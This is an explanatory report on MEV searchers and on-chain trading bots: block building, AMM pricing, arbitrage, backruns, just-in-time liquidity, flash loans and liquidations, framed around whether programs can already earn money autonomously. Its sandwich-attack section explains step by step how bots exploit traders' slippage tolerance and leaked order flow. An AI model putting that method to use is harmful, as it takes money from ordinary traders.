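# MEV searchers and on-chain trading bots as existing autonomous earners

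## What are MEV bots, and how does a trade get into a block?

An MEV bot is a program that trades on a public blockchain and makes money from the order in which transactions take effect. MEV stands for maximal extractable value, the profit someone can obtain by choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. A typical bot watches digital token markets for a trade that has moved a price or is about to, then places its own trade immediately before or after it. The person or firm behind the bot is called a searcher, and the literature often uses the same word for the bot itself.

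A blockchain is a shared record of accounts and balances. Thousands of computers keep copies of it and apply the same rules to each new batch of transactions, called a block. On Ethereum, the subject of most MEV research, validators add the blocks. Each validator has locked up a deposit of ether (ETH), the chain's currency, and can lose part of it for breaking the rules. An Ethereum account is little more than a pair of cryptographic keys. The public key gives the account its address, and whoever holds the private key can sign transactions that spend its funds. A wallet is software that stores the private key and does the signing.

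Ethereum also stores programs called smart contracts, which can hold tokens and run when a transaction calls them. Every validator's computer has to repeat the calculation, so Ethereum charges for it in units of gas. The protocol destroys part of the fee, and the rest, called the priority fee, goes to whoever put the block together. The sender pays for gas even when the transaction fails.

Transactions are atomic, so if one step fails, the chain cancels all of them. A searcher can write a contract that buys a token on one exchange, sells it on another and then compares its balance with the starting balance. If the balance has fallen, the contract aborts, which cancels both trades, and the searcher loses only the gas. Many bots therefore combine a program on an ordinary server, which watches the market, does the calculations and signs transactions, with a contract on the chain that carries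 out the trades.

### How a pool sets its price

Suppose someone wants to buy ETH with 30,000 USDC, a token that its issuer redeems for one US dollar. She could use a centralized exchange (CEX), a company such as Binance that holds its customers' money and matches their orders. Or she could use a decentralized exchange (DEX), where a smart contract carries out the trade. Many DEXs are automated market makers (AMMs). People deposit two tokens in a pool, and the contract computes a price from how much of each token the pool holds.

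The simplest formula keeps the product of the two reserves constant. Let the pool hold x of the token that the buyer pays with and y of the token that she wants. She pays in an amount q, and the pool charges a fee f, which leaves (1 − f)q to trade with. The contract pays out the amount that satisfies

(x + (1 − f)q) × (y − output) = x × y

and solving for the output gives

output = y(1 − f)q / (x + (1 − f)q).

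For example, a pool with 3,000,000 USDC and 1,000 ETH implies a price of $3,000 per ETH. At that price, the buyer's 30,000 USDC would fetch 10 ETH. With a 0.3% fee, the formula gives her 9.872 ETH, so she pays about $3,039 per ETH. The fee accounts for 0.03 ETH of the shortfall, and nearly all the rest is price impact, which occurs because her purchase makes ETH scarcer in the pool. Price impact grows with the size of the trade relative to the pool. If she spent 300,000 USDC instead, she would pay about $3,309 per ETH, about 10% above the starting price.

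Her swap leaves 3,030,000 USDC and 990.13 ETH in the pool, and the next buyer faces a price of about $3,060 per ETH. If a second pool of the original size still trades at $3,000, anyone can buy about 3.5 ETH there, sell them into the first pool and make a little over $72 after both pools' fees. A backrun, one of several strategies searchers use, is a trade placed directly after another to profit from the price change the first one caused.

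The price can also move between when she signs the swap and when it takes effect. Wallets therefore attach a minimum output to a swap, and the contract cancels the trade if it cannot deliver that much. The gap between the expected output and the minimum is her slippage tolerance. It protects her against large moves, but an observer can see from it how much worse a price she would accept.

### From wallet to block

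Her wallet sends the signed swap to a node, a computer that runs the Ethereum software, and the node forwards it to other nodes. The swap then waits in the public mempool, the waiting area for transactions not yet in a block. Before any money changes hands, anyone with a node can read the tokens, the amount, the minimum output and the fee she offers.

A searcher's program simulates the swap on its own copy of the chain, finds the $72 gap that the swap will open and prepares a transaction to close it. This transaction, called a backrun, works only if it runs after the swap and before any rival's backrun. The searcher therefore submits the buyer's swap followed by the backrun as a bundle, a group of transactions that must go into the block together in a fixed order or not at all. The bundle also carries a tip, an extra payment for inclusion or position. The searcher sends it through a private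 channel because rivals could copy a profitable trade from the public mempool. Ordinary users can also send their swaps through private channels, which hides them from most searchers.

The bundle goes to builders, specialists who assemble full blocks and compete to have theirs used. A builder sees the public mempool and everything users and searchers send it privately. It tries combinations of transactions, looking for the block that brings in the most priority fees and tips.

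Validators could do this work themselves, but most leave it to builders. This arrangement is called proposer-builder separation, and one of its aims is to keep validating open to people who aren't skilled at trading. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works in practice through MEV-Boost, add-on software outside Ethereum's own rules. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, and the protocol picks one validator at random as the proposer for each slot. Builders start bidding for a slot when the previous one begins. They send their blocks and bids to relays, intermediaries that both sides trust. At the start of the slot, the proposer picks the highest bid among the relays it is connected to and signs that block's header, which is a short summary of the block. The relay then publishes the whole block, making the swap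 permanently public.

The relay protects the builder and the proposer from each other. Without it, a proposer who saw the full block before signing could copy the profitable trades into a block of its own, and a builder who sent only the header could promise a payment and never deliver the block.

Suppose the searcher takes in $72 from the backrun, spends $2 on gas and tips the builder $60. The $72 is the extracted value, and the remaining $10 is the searcher's net profit. The builder adds the $60 to its other income from the block, bids most of the total to the proposer and keeps the rest. MEV-Boost has no built-in payment for the relay. The buyer paid her gas fee and received her ETH at the price her own trade produced, so the backrun took nothing from her. A purchase placed ahead of hers would have raised the price she paid.

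Ethereum's developers plan to build the separation of builders and proposers into the protocol with an upgrade called Glamsterdam. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026), they agreed in late November to activate it on a test network on December 15 but had not set a date for the main chain. Until the upgrade reaches the main chain, MEV-Boost remains the usual route.

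### Where the term comes from

*SoK*, a history of MEV research (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), traces concern about MEV to a Reddit post of August 12, 2014, about a year before Ethereum went live. In it, an algorithmic trader with the pseudonym pmcgoohan warned that miners could see pending transactions and insert their own before and after a victim's trade. In Ethereum's early design, miners did the job that validators do now, competing for each block by using computing power. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, acknowledged the concern in a reply.

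*Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), by Philip Daian and colleagues, introduced the term "miner extractable value" (MEV). Daian and colleagues documented bots that outbid one another on gas fees to reach the same arbitrage first, and counted more than $6 million in revenue from one simple kind of arbitrage. Mancino and Sevim point out that this was a lower bound, since the method missed many strategies. Daian and colleagues were at least as concerned about the chain's security. If an old block contained enough profit, a miner might earn more by rewriting the chain's history to capture it than by extending the chain. Researchers later changed "miner" to "maximal" because others could capture the value too, and Ethereum stopped using miners in 2022.

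Mancino and Sevim also give the formal definition for a single chain:

MEV(s₀, A) = max profit(s₀, σ), over all σ in Σ(A).

Here s₀ is the state of the chain before the block, including every pool's reserves, and A is the set of pending actions. Σ(A) contains every ordering of every subset of A, so the definition covers leaving a transaction out as well as moving it. The definition is exact enough for computer-checked proofs, and Bartoletti and colleagues have used the proof assistant Lean to verify the optimal way to trade around a victim's swap in an AMM.

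The formula gives the maximum profit, that of a participant with perfect information and full control over transaction order. Realized MEV is the amount that searchers and block producers actually capture, and it is smaller because trades fail, arrive late or meet competition. Studies of bot earnings measure realized MEV and can count only the trades that their methods detect.

### Layer 2 chains and Solana

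A layer 2 is a cheaper, faster chain that settles to Ethereum, such as Base, Optimism or Arbitrum. On these chains a single operator, the sequencer, orders the transactions. Users send their swaps straight to the sequencer, and there is no public mempool. A searcher usually learns of a swap only after the sequencer has placed it, so it is hard to trade ahead of anyone, and arbitrage is the main business.

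Solana is a separate blockchain with its own currency, SOL, and runs much faster than Ethereum. According to Solana Foundation's *Reduced Slot Times* (2026), the network cut its slots from 400 to 200 milliseconds in four steps, the last on October 9, 2026. Sixty Solana slots now fit into one Ethereum slot. Validators take turns as leader, and each turn lasts four slots, or 0.8 seconds.

Solana has never had a mempool like Ethereum's, because transactions go more or less directly to the current leader or the next one. The *Solana MEV Report* by Helius, a company that runs Solana infrastructure, describes how Jito, a supplier of validator software, once gave searchers a 200-millisecond preview of incoming transactions as a substitute. Many used it for sandwich attacks, buying just before a victim's purchase and selling just after it. Jito closed the preview in March 2024, giving up considerable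 revenue. Private mempools with selected members have since taken over some of that activity, and several validator operators have reported lucrative offers to join one.

Jito still runs an auction for position, with rules set out in its developer guide, *Low Latency Transaction Send*. A bundle may contain up to five transactions, which execute in the listed order within one slot. If one fails, none reaches the chain. Auctions run every 50 milliseconds. Bundles that compete for the same accounts, such as the same pool, bid against each other, while unrelated bundles go through separate auctions at the same time. The minimum tip is 1,000 lamports, or one millionth of a SOL, though Jito warns that this may not be enough when demand is high.

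*Just in case* (Blockworks, 2026) reports that validators with roughly 60% of all staked SOL ran Jito's block-building software in the first quarter of 2026. Jito handled $19.85 million in tips on 1.04 billion transactions that quarter, an average of about two cents each. Not all of the tips came from searchers, since many applications also pay them to get their users' transactions through quickly. Part of Jito's network has moved to a newer system, the Block Assembly Marketplace, which Helius describes as an encrypted mempool inside secure hardware, where transactions stay confidential until they execute.

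In early December 2026 the three types of chain compare as follows.

| | Ethereum | Layer 2 (Base, Optimism, Arbitrum) | Solana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per slot or block | 12 seconds | Usually 2 seconds or less | 0.2 seconds |
| Who orders transactions | Competing builders; the proposer takes the highest bid | One sequencer | The current leader, often with Jito's software |
| Who can see a pending trade | Anyone, unless the sender uses a private channel | The sequencer's operator | The leader, services that forward transactions, members of private mempools |
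| How a searcher pays for position | Priority fee and tip to the builder | Usually a priority fee to the operator | Priority fee and Jito tip |

### Trading without a bank account

Nobody who handles a trade on its way into a block needs to know who the trader is. A bank or stockbroker checks the identity of a person or company before opening an account. A blockchain address requires only a random number, from which software can compute the keys in a fraction of a second at no cost. Whoever or whatever holds the private key controls the funds. When Wu and colleagues studied 23 large searchers on Ethereum, they referred to two by name, the trading firms Wintermute and SCP, and to the other 21 by labels they made up to replace the contract addresses.

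MEV bots matter to the question of whether an AI system could earn money on its own because they are programs that already hold funds, pay their own gas and tips, and trade again with what remains, all without a bank account. Someone still has to write the bot, rent the server it runs on and, usually, put the first ETH or SOL into its account.

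## How do the bots make money?

Most strategies use a front-run, which is a trade placed ahead of someone else's, a backrun, which is a trade placed after it, or both. Mancino and Sevim classify arbitrage as a backrun because the bot reacts to a price that another trade has already moved. A sandwich attack uses both. The strategies also differ in who pays for the profit and in how much the bot can lose when only part of a trade goes through.

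### Arbitrage between two pools

Suppose two pools on the same chain trade ETH against USDC, each with a 0.3% fee. The first holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, which implies a price of $2,000 per ETH. The second holds 1,000 ETH and 2,100,000 USDC, which implies a price of $2,100. A bot that tracks both pools' reserves detects the 5% gap and submits a single transaction that buys ETH in the first pool and sells it in the second.

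Each dollar the bot spends raises the price in the first pool and lowers it in the second, so the gap closes as it trades. At the best size, the last dollar spent brings back exactly one dollar. Let U₁ and E₁ be the first pool's reserves of USDC and ETH, U₂ and E₂ the second pool's, and g = 1 − f the share of a payment that remains after the fee f. Feeding the output of the first swap into the second gives the USDC that comes back when the bot spends q:

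R(q) = g²E₁U₂q / (U₁E₂ + (gE₂ + g²E₁)q).

The profit R(q) − q is largest where the slope of R equals 1, which gives

q* = (g√(U₁E₁U₂E₂) − U₁E₂) / (gE₂ + g²E₁).

Silva and Livshits (2024) derive the same formula in *Atomic Execution is Not Enough for Arbitrage Profit Extraction in Shared Sequencers* by requiring the two prices to end up equal after fees.

With these reserves, q* is about 21,719 USDC. The bot spends this on 10.71 ETH, at an average price of $2,028, and sells the ETH for 22,188 USDC, at an average of $2,072. Its profit is about $470 before gas and tips. If its trades hadn't moved prices, the $100 gap would have earned it $1,071 on 10.71 ETH before pool fees. Price impact reduces that by about $470, and the two pool fees reduce it by about $130.

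The trade leaves the pools at roughly $2,044 and $2,056. The remaining gap of 0.6% equals the two fees, so nobody can profit from closing it. A bot loses little by missing the exact size, because profit changes slowly near its maximum. A bot that traded 70% of the best size would still make $428. *Pools as Portfolios* (2026), an analysis of arbitrage against AMM pools, describes arbitrageurs trading 54–71% of the best size and still capturing 81–99% of the profit.

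Profit grows in proportion to the depth of the pools. Pools ten times as deep would yield $4,700 on a trade of $217,000, and pools a tenth as deep would yield $47. Profit falls much faster than the gap does. With the original reserves, a gap of 2.5% yields about $88 and a gap of 1% about $4.

Many trades are tiny. Helius describes one on Solana, made just after the price of SOL had moved elsewhere. Traders on Phoenix, an order-book exchange, had updated their offers, but a pool on the exchange Orca still quoted the old price. A searcher bought 2.115 SOL from the pool for 45 USDC, sold it on Phoenix and made under three cents.

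The people who deposited tokens in the pool with the outdated price pay for this profit, since their pool sells tokens for too little or buys them for too much. Other traders benefit because they find similar prices wherever they trade. The bot's main risk is that a rival closes the price gap first, in which case the bot loses the gas fee.

### Sandwich attacks

A sandwich bot looks for a pending purchase whose slippage tolerance leaves room for a worse price. Suppose a trader wants to spend 20,000 USDC on ETH in the first pool, with its original reserves, and accepts 1% slippage. Without pool fees she would expect 9.901 ETH and accept no less than 9.802. The bot buys first, spending the amount a that pushes her down to exactly that minimum:

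(2,000,000 + a) × (2,020,000 + a) = 2,000,000 × 2,020,000 / 0.99.

The solution is about 10,126 USDC, which buys the bot 5.037 ETH. The victim's purchase then raises the price further, and the bot sells its ETH for 10,328 USDC, a gain of about $202.

With the 0.3% fee, the bot spends 10,141 USDC and gets back 10,281, so its gain drops to about $140 before gas and tips. The victim receives 9.773 ETH instead of 9.872, a loss of about $200. Nearly all of the difference between the victim's loss and the bot's gain goes to the pool's depositors as fees on the bot's two trades. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) reports a similar split for 2,932 real attacks on privately sent Ethereum trades in November and December 2024. Victims lost $409,237 and attackers made $293,786, or 72 cents for each dollar lost.

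A tighter tolerance protects the trader. At 0.5%, the bot in the example would gain only about $70. *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2022) shows that the pool fee also limits the attack. The bot pays the fee twice, on an amount that grows with the attack, so beyond a certain size a larger attack earns less, even if the victim would accept any price. The fees also make small trades safe. In the example pool, a purchase below about $6,000 moves the price too little to cover the bot's two fees, whatever tolerance the buyer sets.

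In a sandwich attack, the bot may need far more money than its victim spends. In a December 2024 attack on Solana that Helius documented, the victim spent 0.33 SOL on a newly launched token. The attacker bought 14.63 SOL worth of the token beforehand, sold it afterwards and made a profit of 0.01678 SOL ($3.35). A flash loan cannot supply the money for the purchase, because the borrower must repay it within one transaction and the victim's transaction comes between the purchase and the sale.

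When the victim's trade is public, the attacker can put its own purchase, the victim's trade and its own sale into one bundle. If the victim cancels or a rival attacks the trade first, the bundle does not execute. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.79 million sandwiches on public Ethereum trades between July 2023 and June 2026. The bot's purchase typically landed directly before the victim's trade and its sale directly after, and 98.9% of the attacks were profitable before gas.

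Public trades fell from 60% of Ethereum swaps in mid-2023 to below 20% by mid-2026. Some bots attack private trades instead, buying and selling without knowing exactly where the victim's transaction will land. Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 such attacks on Ethereum by seven bots, which probably belong to one operator. A median of 58 transactions separated the bot's purchase from the victim's trade, and a median of 131 separated that trade from the bot's sale. Anyone else who trades in the pool during that time can spoil the attack. Such a trade occurred in 96.2% of the unprofitable attacks but only 22.4% of the profitable ones. Even so, 91.9% of the attacks made a gain before gas.

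Bots may learn of trades that users have tried to hide through order-flow auctions, where searchers bid for the right to trade after a user and the user gets part of the bid. About two thirds of the victims of successful private attacks had sent their trades through such an auction. To bid, searchers need some information about the trade. One auction, Blink, shows approved searchers the whole transaction. Two others, MEV-Share and MEVBlocker, hide different details, so a searcher who follows both can match their announcements and learn more than either reveals. This evidence makes the auctions a plausible source of the leaks, but it does not prove that the attackers used them.

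Bots exploit different weaknesses on other chains. Tron processes transactions in order of arrival, so a bot that spots a purchase in the public mempool tries to get its own purchase to the block producer first. On Base, one bot's attacks coincided with a fault that leaked pending transactions. Other bots targeted traders who were so predictable that the bots didn't need to see their trades in advance.

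### Backruns

A backrun profits from the price impact of the user's trade, as in the $72 trade described earlier, so the largest profits come from backrunning trades that are large relative to their pool.

The best-known case happened on Solana on January 10, 2024. According to Helius, someone bought $8.9 million worth of a token called WIF in a single transaction, when all the pools together held only a few million dollars of liquidity. The price jumped from $0.20 to $3. A searcher bought 490,144 WIF for 703 SOL in a pool that the purchase had not drained, then sold them for 19,036 SOL in a pool that it had drained. After paying a tip of 890 SOL, the searcher kept 17,442 SOL, about $1.8 million at the time. The buyer could have avoided much of the loss by splitting the order into smaller trades.

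A backrun needs a second place to trade, and many tokens don't have one. Backruns would reduce a sandwich attacker's profit, so their absence may explain why private trades remain open to sandwich attacks even when an auction has shown them to backrunners. Heimbach and colleagues examined 31,259 sandwich victims and checked whether a backrun of the victim's trade alone could have been profitable. They ruled it out for 62.1%, usually because at least one of the two tokens had no other active pool. Only 1.5% had a simple two-pool backrun that would have covered its gas.

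A backrunner's risk is losing to a rival, since several searchers usually want the position directly behind the user's trade and only one can have it.

### Just-in-time liquidity

A bot can also profit from a large swap by taking the other side of it. In pools with concentrated liquidity, such as those on the exchange Uniswap v3, depositors choose a price range and earn fees only while the price is inside it. These pools divide prices into steps of 0.01%, called ticks (Wen, Cai and colleagues, *EVAGE*, 2026). A deposit placed within a few ticks supports as much trading there as a far larger deposit spread over a wide range.

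When the bot detects a large pending swap, it sends a bundle containing its own deposit, the user's swap and the withdrawal of the deposit. If a user buys $1,000,000 worth of ETH in a pool with a 0.05% fee, the fee is $500. A bot that supplies 90% of the liquidity in the relevant price range collects $450, and the regular depositors share the other $50. The user usually gets a better price because the extra liquidity reduces the price impact.

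The bot has to exchange about $900,000 of ETH for USDC to earn that $450. If buying the ETH back costs $450 more than the bot received for it, the profit is gone. The capital requirement and the need for a large, visible swap keep the strategy rare. *Strategic Analysis of Just-In-Time Liquidity Provision in Concentrated Liquidity Market Makers* (2025) identifies 6,829 cases among about a million transactions in one ETH–USDC pool on Uniswap v3 from January to June 2024.

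*Impermanent Loss in Uniswap v3* (2021) reports that regular depositors lost more to price movements, on average, than they earned in fees, so any fees the bot takes from them add to that loss. The bot avoids most of this risk because it knows which trade it will face and withdraws its funds right afterwards.

### Arbitrage with a centralized exchange

Prices on a centralized exchange move continuously, but the price in an Ethereum pool can change only when a new block arrives. If ETH rises on Binance between blocks, the pool's price is out of date. In CEX-DEX arbitrage, a bot buys ETH from the pool and sells the same amount on Binance, or does the reverse when the price has fallen. The pool's depositors bear the loss, as in any arbitrage against an outdated price.

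No contract can tie the two trades together. The sale on Binance takes effect almost immediately, while the purchase from the pool has to wait for a block and may never get into one. Wu and colleagues assume that searchers buy from the pool first and sell on the exchange only after confirmation, which briefly exposes them to price changes. In *Second Thoughts*, Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026) model a trader who starts both trades at the same time. Both descriptions are assumptions, because outsiders cannot observe searchers' trades on the exchange.

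In the model of Adadurov and colleagues, a trader who sells ETH on an exchange may fail to buy the replacement from the pool. The trader can then buy it back on the exchange immediately, try the pool again in the next block, or wait a moment for a better price. For example, suppose ETH costs $2,000 in the pool, including the fee, and sells for $2,010 on Binance. A trader who completes both trades with 10 ETH makes $100. If the pool purchase fails and the Binance price has meanwhile risen to $2,015, the trader loses $50 by buying back there. If the pool purchase has a 35% chance of succeeding, the expected profit is only $2.50.

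The model's trader therefore skips many gaps that look profitable, and acts only if

expected profit − λ × standard deviation of profit ≥ θ,

where λ measures the dislike of risk and θ is the smallest acceptable profit. Shorter waits make the outcome more certain. In simulations based on prices from July to September 2025, again with a 35% chance of success, cutting the wait from 12 seconds to one raised the number of arbitrage trades by 535% and their volume by 203%. The result comes from a model, but it suggests that uncertainty about the pool leg holds back a good deal of trading.

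Position in the block matters too. Earlier research reviewed by Adadurov and colleagues found nearly all CEX-DEX trades at the very top of blocks, where a bot reaches the pool before anyone else has corrected the price. Searchers therefore need a fast program, an exchange account and good access to builders.

### Arbitrage between chains

The same token can also trade at different prices on different chains, such as Ethereum and Arbitrum. A bot that keeps ETH and USDC on both chains can buy on one and sell on the other almost simultaneously. Its holdings gradually become lopsided, so it occasionally has to move tokens back. A bot without this inventory buys on the first chain, sends the tokens through a bridge (a service that transfers them between chains), and sells them on arrival. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) cites average completion times of 9 seconds with inventory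 and 242 seconds with a bridge.

The delay matters because the price gaps are small. In a sample of 23,000 swaps from February and March 2026, Ye and colleagues found an average gap of 0.044% between Ethereum and Arbitrum and 0.013% between Arbitrum and Base. On a $10,000 trade, that is $4.40 and $1.30. They estimate ETH's volatility at 3.74% a day, which implies a typical move of about 0.2% in 242 seconds, more than four times the larger gap. Bridging also reveals the planned trade, since anyone can see the transfer leave the first chain and trade on the second chain before it arrives.

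Ye and colleagues calculate that a $10,000 trade between layer 2 chains would cover its costs 63% of the time, while trades involving Ethereum need $50,000 or more for similar odds. These estimates look optimistic because the model includes gas and bridge fees but not pool fees. Even in the cheapest pools they sampled, the fees for two swaps, at 0.01% each, would exceed the average price gap between Arbitrum and Base.

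If the two pools from the first example were on different chains, one swap could go through while the other failed. Suppose the bot has spent 21,719 USDC on 10.71 ETH and its sale fails. If ETH trades at $2,050 on the wider market, the bot can sell there and still make about $240. At $2,000, it loses about $300. Silva and Livshits show that either swap is profitable by itself whenever the market price lies between the average prices of the two swaps. Making the swaps atomic would then lower the bot's expected profit.

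### Blind probing on layer 2 chains

On a layer 2 chain, a bot can't see pending trades, and one that waits for the next block before calculating a trade is often too late. Many bots therefore send transactions without knowing whether a profitable trade exists. Each transaction calls a contract that reads the current prices in a set of pools and trades only if it finds one. Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, call this "optimistic MEV".

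Two transactions on Base called the same function of one contract. In the first, the contract checked several pools and stopped. In the second, it swapped ETH for a token called TYBG and back again at a profit. One bot on Optimism sent an identical instruction 7,979,548 times and traded 8,251 times, about once in every 967 attempts.

Arbitrage attempts lead to a trade far more often on some chains than on others. Solmaz and colleagues studied transactions from August 2023 to May 2025 in which arbitrage contracts contacted a DEX. The share that led to a trade was 6.3% on Base, 12% on Optimism, 52.6% on Arbitrum and 95.8% on Ethereum. Base and Optimism order transactions mainly by fee, so a bot can offer a low fee and land late in the block, behind trades that may have moved a price. Arbitrum processed transactions in order of arrival for most of the period and has a higher minimum fee, which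 makes blind attempts less attractive.

*There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2026) counts success differently and reports even lower rates, 2% on Base and 4.8% on Optimism, between September 2023 and July 2025. Its figures include bots that probe for liquidations, in which a bot repays a risky loan and receives the borrower's collateral at a discount. The paper also describes a mixed approach where the bot calculates a minimum trade size in advance, and the contract then increases it if conditions have improved or cancels the trade if they have worsened.

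A failed probe costs only a small fee, although the fees add up. The probes also compete with other users' transactions for block space. In the first quarter of 2025, according to Solmaz and colleagues, arbitrage bots used 51% of all gas on Base and 55% on Optimism.

### The strategies compared

| Strategy | Atomic? | Capital needed | Speed needed | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage between pools | Yes | The size of the trade; a flash loan can supply it | High: the first bot takes the gap | Aligns prices, at the expense of depositors in the outdated pool |
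| Sandwich attack | Yes, in a bundle around a public trade; no against private trades | Own funds, sometimes many times the victim's trade | High: the bot must act before the victim's trade executes | Victim gets a worse price |
| Backrun | Yes | As for arbitrage between pools | High: only one bot can trade directly behind the user | Leaves the user's price unchanged and corrects the pool's |
| Just-in-time liquidity | Yes, in a bundle; buying back the tokens sold is separate | Very large: most of the value of the user's swap | High: the deposit must arrive before the swap | User gets a better price; regular depositors lose fees |
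| CEX-DEX arbitrage | No | Funds on the exchange and on the chain | Very high, on both sides | Updates the pool's price at its depositors' expense |
| Cross-chain arbitrage with inventory | No | Funds on every chain used | High: about 9 seconds to complete | Aligns prices between chains |
| Cross-chain arbitrage with a bridge | No | One trade's worth, tied up for minutes | Limited by the bridge: about 4 minutes | Aligns prices between chains, more slowly |
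| Blind probing | Yes | Fees for many failed attempts; a flash loan can fund the trade | Moderate: frequent attempts partly replace fast reactions | Aligns prices but fills blocks with failed attempts |

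## Can a bot start with no money of its own?

A bot can use a flash loan to borrow almost all the money it needs for a trade that fits into one transaction. The loan requires no collateral, but the borrower must repay it within that same transaction. According to *Towards A First Step to Understand Flash Loan and Its Applications* (2020), this lets traders "without much capital" carry out arbitrage and liquidations. The bot still needs some ETH of its own for gas.

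### How a flash loan works

Suppose a bot wants to make the arbitrage between two pools described earlier, which takes 21,719 USDC. It can borrow that sum from Aave, a large lending protocol. Aave's documentation sets out the steps:

1. The bot's contract asks Aave's pool for 21,719 USDC.
2. The pool sends the tokens and then calls a function in the bot's contract.
3. That function buys ETH in the cheaper pool and sells it in the dearer one for 22,188 USDC.
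4. Aave's pool collects the 21,719 USDC plus a fee of about $11, and the bot keeps about $458 before gas and tips.

If the contract can't pay in step 4, the transaction fails and the chain cancels every step, including the loan itself. Aave therefore bears almost no credit risk and has no reason to ask who the borrower is. Its main remaining risk is a bug in its own contract. (Thieves also use flash loans to exploit bugs in other contracts, but that is theft and not trading.)

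Flash loan fees are low. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) traces the idea of these loans to a project called Marble. It reports that Aave, which began advertising them in January 2020, charged 0.09%. Aave's current version launched with a fee of 0.05%, which a governance vote can change. *Standardized Flash Loan Interface*, a guide for developers, also covers loans from Balancer and Morpho. Morpho's contract charges no fee, and Balancer has usually set its fee to zero.

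Uniswap's pools offer a similar feature called a flash swap. *AAVE Source Code Analysis* explains that the pool sends the tokens first and collects payment at the end of the transaction, charging only its normal swap fee. The borrower can pay in a different token from the one it received, according to *EIP-3156*, a flash loan standard from Ethereum Improvement Proposals. An arbitrage that begins in a Uniswap pool therefore needs no separate lender.

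### How liquidation works

On Aave, people borrow tokens by depositing other tokens as collateral. Aave can't pursue a borrower who fails to repay, so the collateral has to be worth more than the debt. When the margin gets too small, Aave lets anyone repay part of the debt and take collateral worth slightly more in return. Bots do most of these repayments, which are called liquidations.

Aave measures the margin with a health factor, which Sevim and Torres (2026), in *Signals and Spoils*, write as

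H = Σ(collateral × price × liquidation threshold) / Σ(debt × price).

The liquidation threshold is the share of the collateral's value that Aave counts when it calculates the loan's health factor, H. Anyone can liquidate the loan once H falls below 1. Suppose a borrower has deposited 4 ETH, with a threshold of 83%, and owes 10,000 USDC. At $3,100 per ETH, H is 1.03. At $3,000, H is 0.996, and the loan is open to liquidation.

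The close factor is the largest share of a debt that a liquidator may repay at once. It is normally half, but rises to the whole debt when the health factor drops below 0.95. The liquidation bonus is the extra collateral the liquidator receives, often 5% to 10% of the debt repaid. In October 2025, a bot repaid about $157,000, or 98%, of one borrower's debt and took 16,961 LINK tokens. The borrower described the loss in the discussion of a report by Chaos Labs (2025), a firm that analyzes risk in lending protocols. With LINK's 7% bonus, the bot received about $11,000 more than it repaid.

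A contract can't look up the price of ETH on Binance, so it relies on a price oracle, a service that posts outside prices to the chain. Aave mostly uses Chainlink. In Sevim and Torres's data, Chainlink updated its main ETH price on Ethereum when the price had moved by 0.5% or an hour had passed. On Arbitrum, a move of 0.05% was enough. A loan usually becomes open to liquidation when an update arrives, so bots compete to get their transactions placed directly after it.

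On layer 2 chains, liquidators can't see a price update coming, so many rely on blind probing. Sevim and Torres found that 57% of the liquidators active on Arbitrum, Base and Optimism on October 10, 2025 did so. Prices on one chain can also help a bot time its attempts on another. In about two thirds of the Arbitrum cases that Sevim and Torres could compare, Chainlink's prices on Optimism showed the loan crossing the threshold first, by an average of 19 seconds.

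Aave's contracts act on the oracle's price even when it is wrong. In 2026 a configuration error undervalued wstETH, a token that represents staked ETH, by 2.85%. According to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations*, 34 accounts lost collateral and liquidators gained about 499 ETH.

### What one liquidation earns

Suppose ETH falls to $3,000 and a bot liquidates the example loan. It borrows 5,000 USDC from Aave in a flash loan, repays half the borrower's debt and claims $5,250 worth of ETH. Aave keeps a tenth of the bonus, about the share it took in October 2025. The bot sells its ETH in a pool that holds 1,000 ETH and 3,000,000 USDC and charges a 0.3% fee. Gas costs $5, and the bot offers the builder a $150 tip.

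| | USD |
|---|---|
| Liquidation bonus (5% of $5,000) | 250.00 |
| Aave's share of the bonus | −25.00 |
| Pool fee and price impact when selling the ETH | −24.71 |
| Flash-loan fee (0.05%) | −2.50 |
| Gas | −5.00 |
| Tip to the builder | −150.00 |
| **Net profit** | **42.79** |

A competitor with 5,000 USDC of its own would save only the $2.50 fee. The borrower is left with 2.25 ETH, a debt of 5,000 USDC and a health factor of 1.12.

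The gas and tip figures are assumptions, and competition can push the actual amounts much higher. Datum Labs' *Lending Intelligence Terminal* (2026) lists profits of $15,590 and $1,920, apparently before and after transaction costs, for a liquidation of about $433,000 on April 14, 2026.

Some loans aren't worth liquidating. After the October 2025 crash, Chaos Labs found a position with about $88,000 of debt and $2 of collateral, so nobody had an incentive to repay it.

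### How often do bots use flash loans?

*Rolling in the Shadows* (2024) measured how many arbitrages and liquidations used a flash loan from Aave or Balancer between early 2021 and August 2023.

| Chain | Arbitrages | Liquidations |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 0.24% | 5.64% |
| Arbitrum | 6.71% | 48.88% |
| Optimism | 13.23% | 58.95% |

These shares leave out Uniswap's flash swaps, so the true figures are higher, particularly for arbitrage. An earlier study of Ethereum, *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (2022), found similar shares, with flash loans used in 0.29% of 3.46 million arbitrages, 5.09% of 32,819 liquidations and none of 1.02 million sandwich attacks.

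Most arbitrages are too small to justify a loan. In the two-pool example, a 1% price gap calls for a trade of about $1,980, which yields about $4. Aave's fee would take $1 of that and the loan would also add to the gas bill, so a searcher who already has $2,000 has no reason to borrow.

Liquidations need larger sums at unpredictable times, in whichever token the borrower owes. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) found that liquidators used 623 flash loans worth $483.83 million in total, an average of about $777,000 each. Lower gas costs on layer 2 chains probably help explain why flash loans are much more common there.

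### Who wins liquidations, and what do crashes pay?

Most liquidations earn little. *Rolling in the Shadows* reports that the median liquidation on Ethereum made $117 after gas and tips, while the mean was $5,324. On Optimism the median was 67 cents. A small number of large liquidations, many of them during crashes, bring in most of the money.

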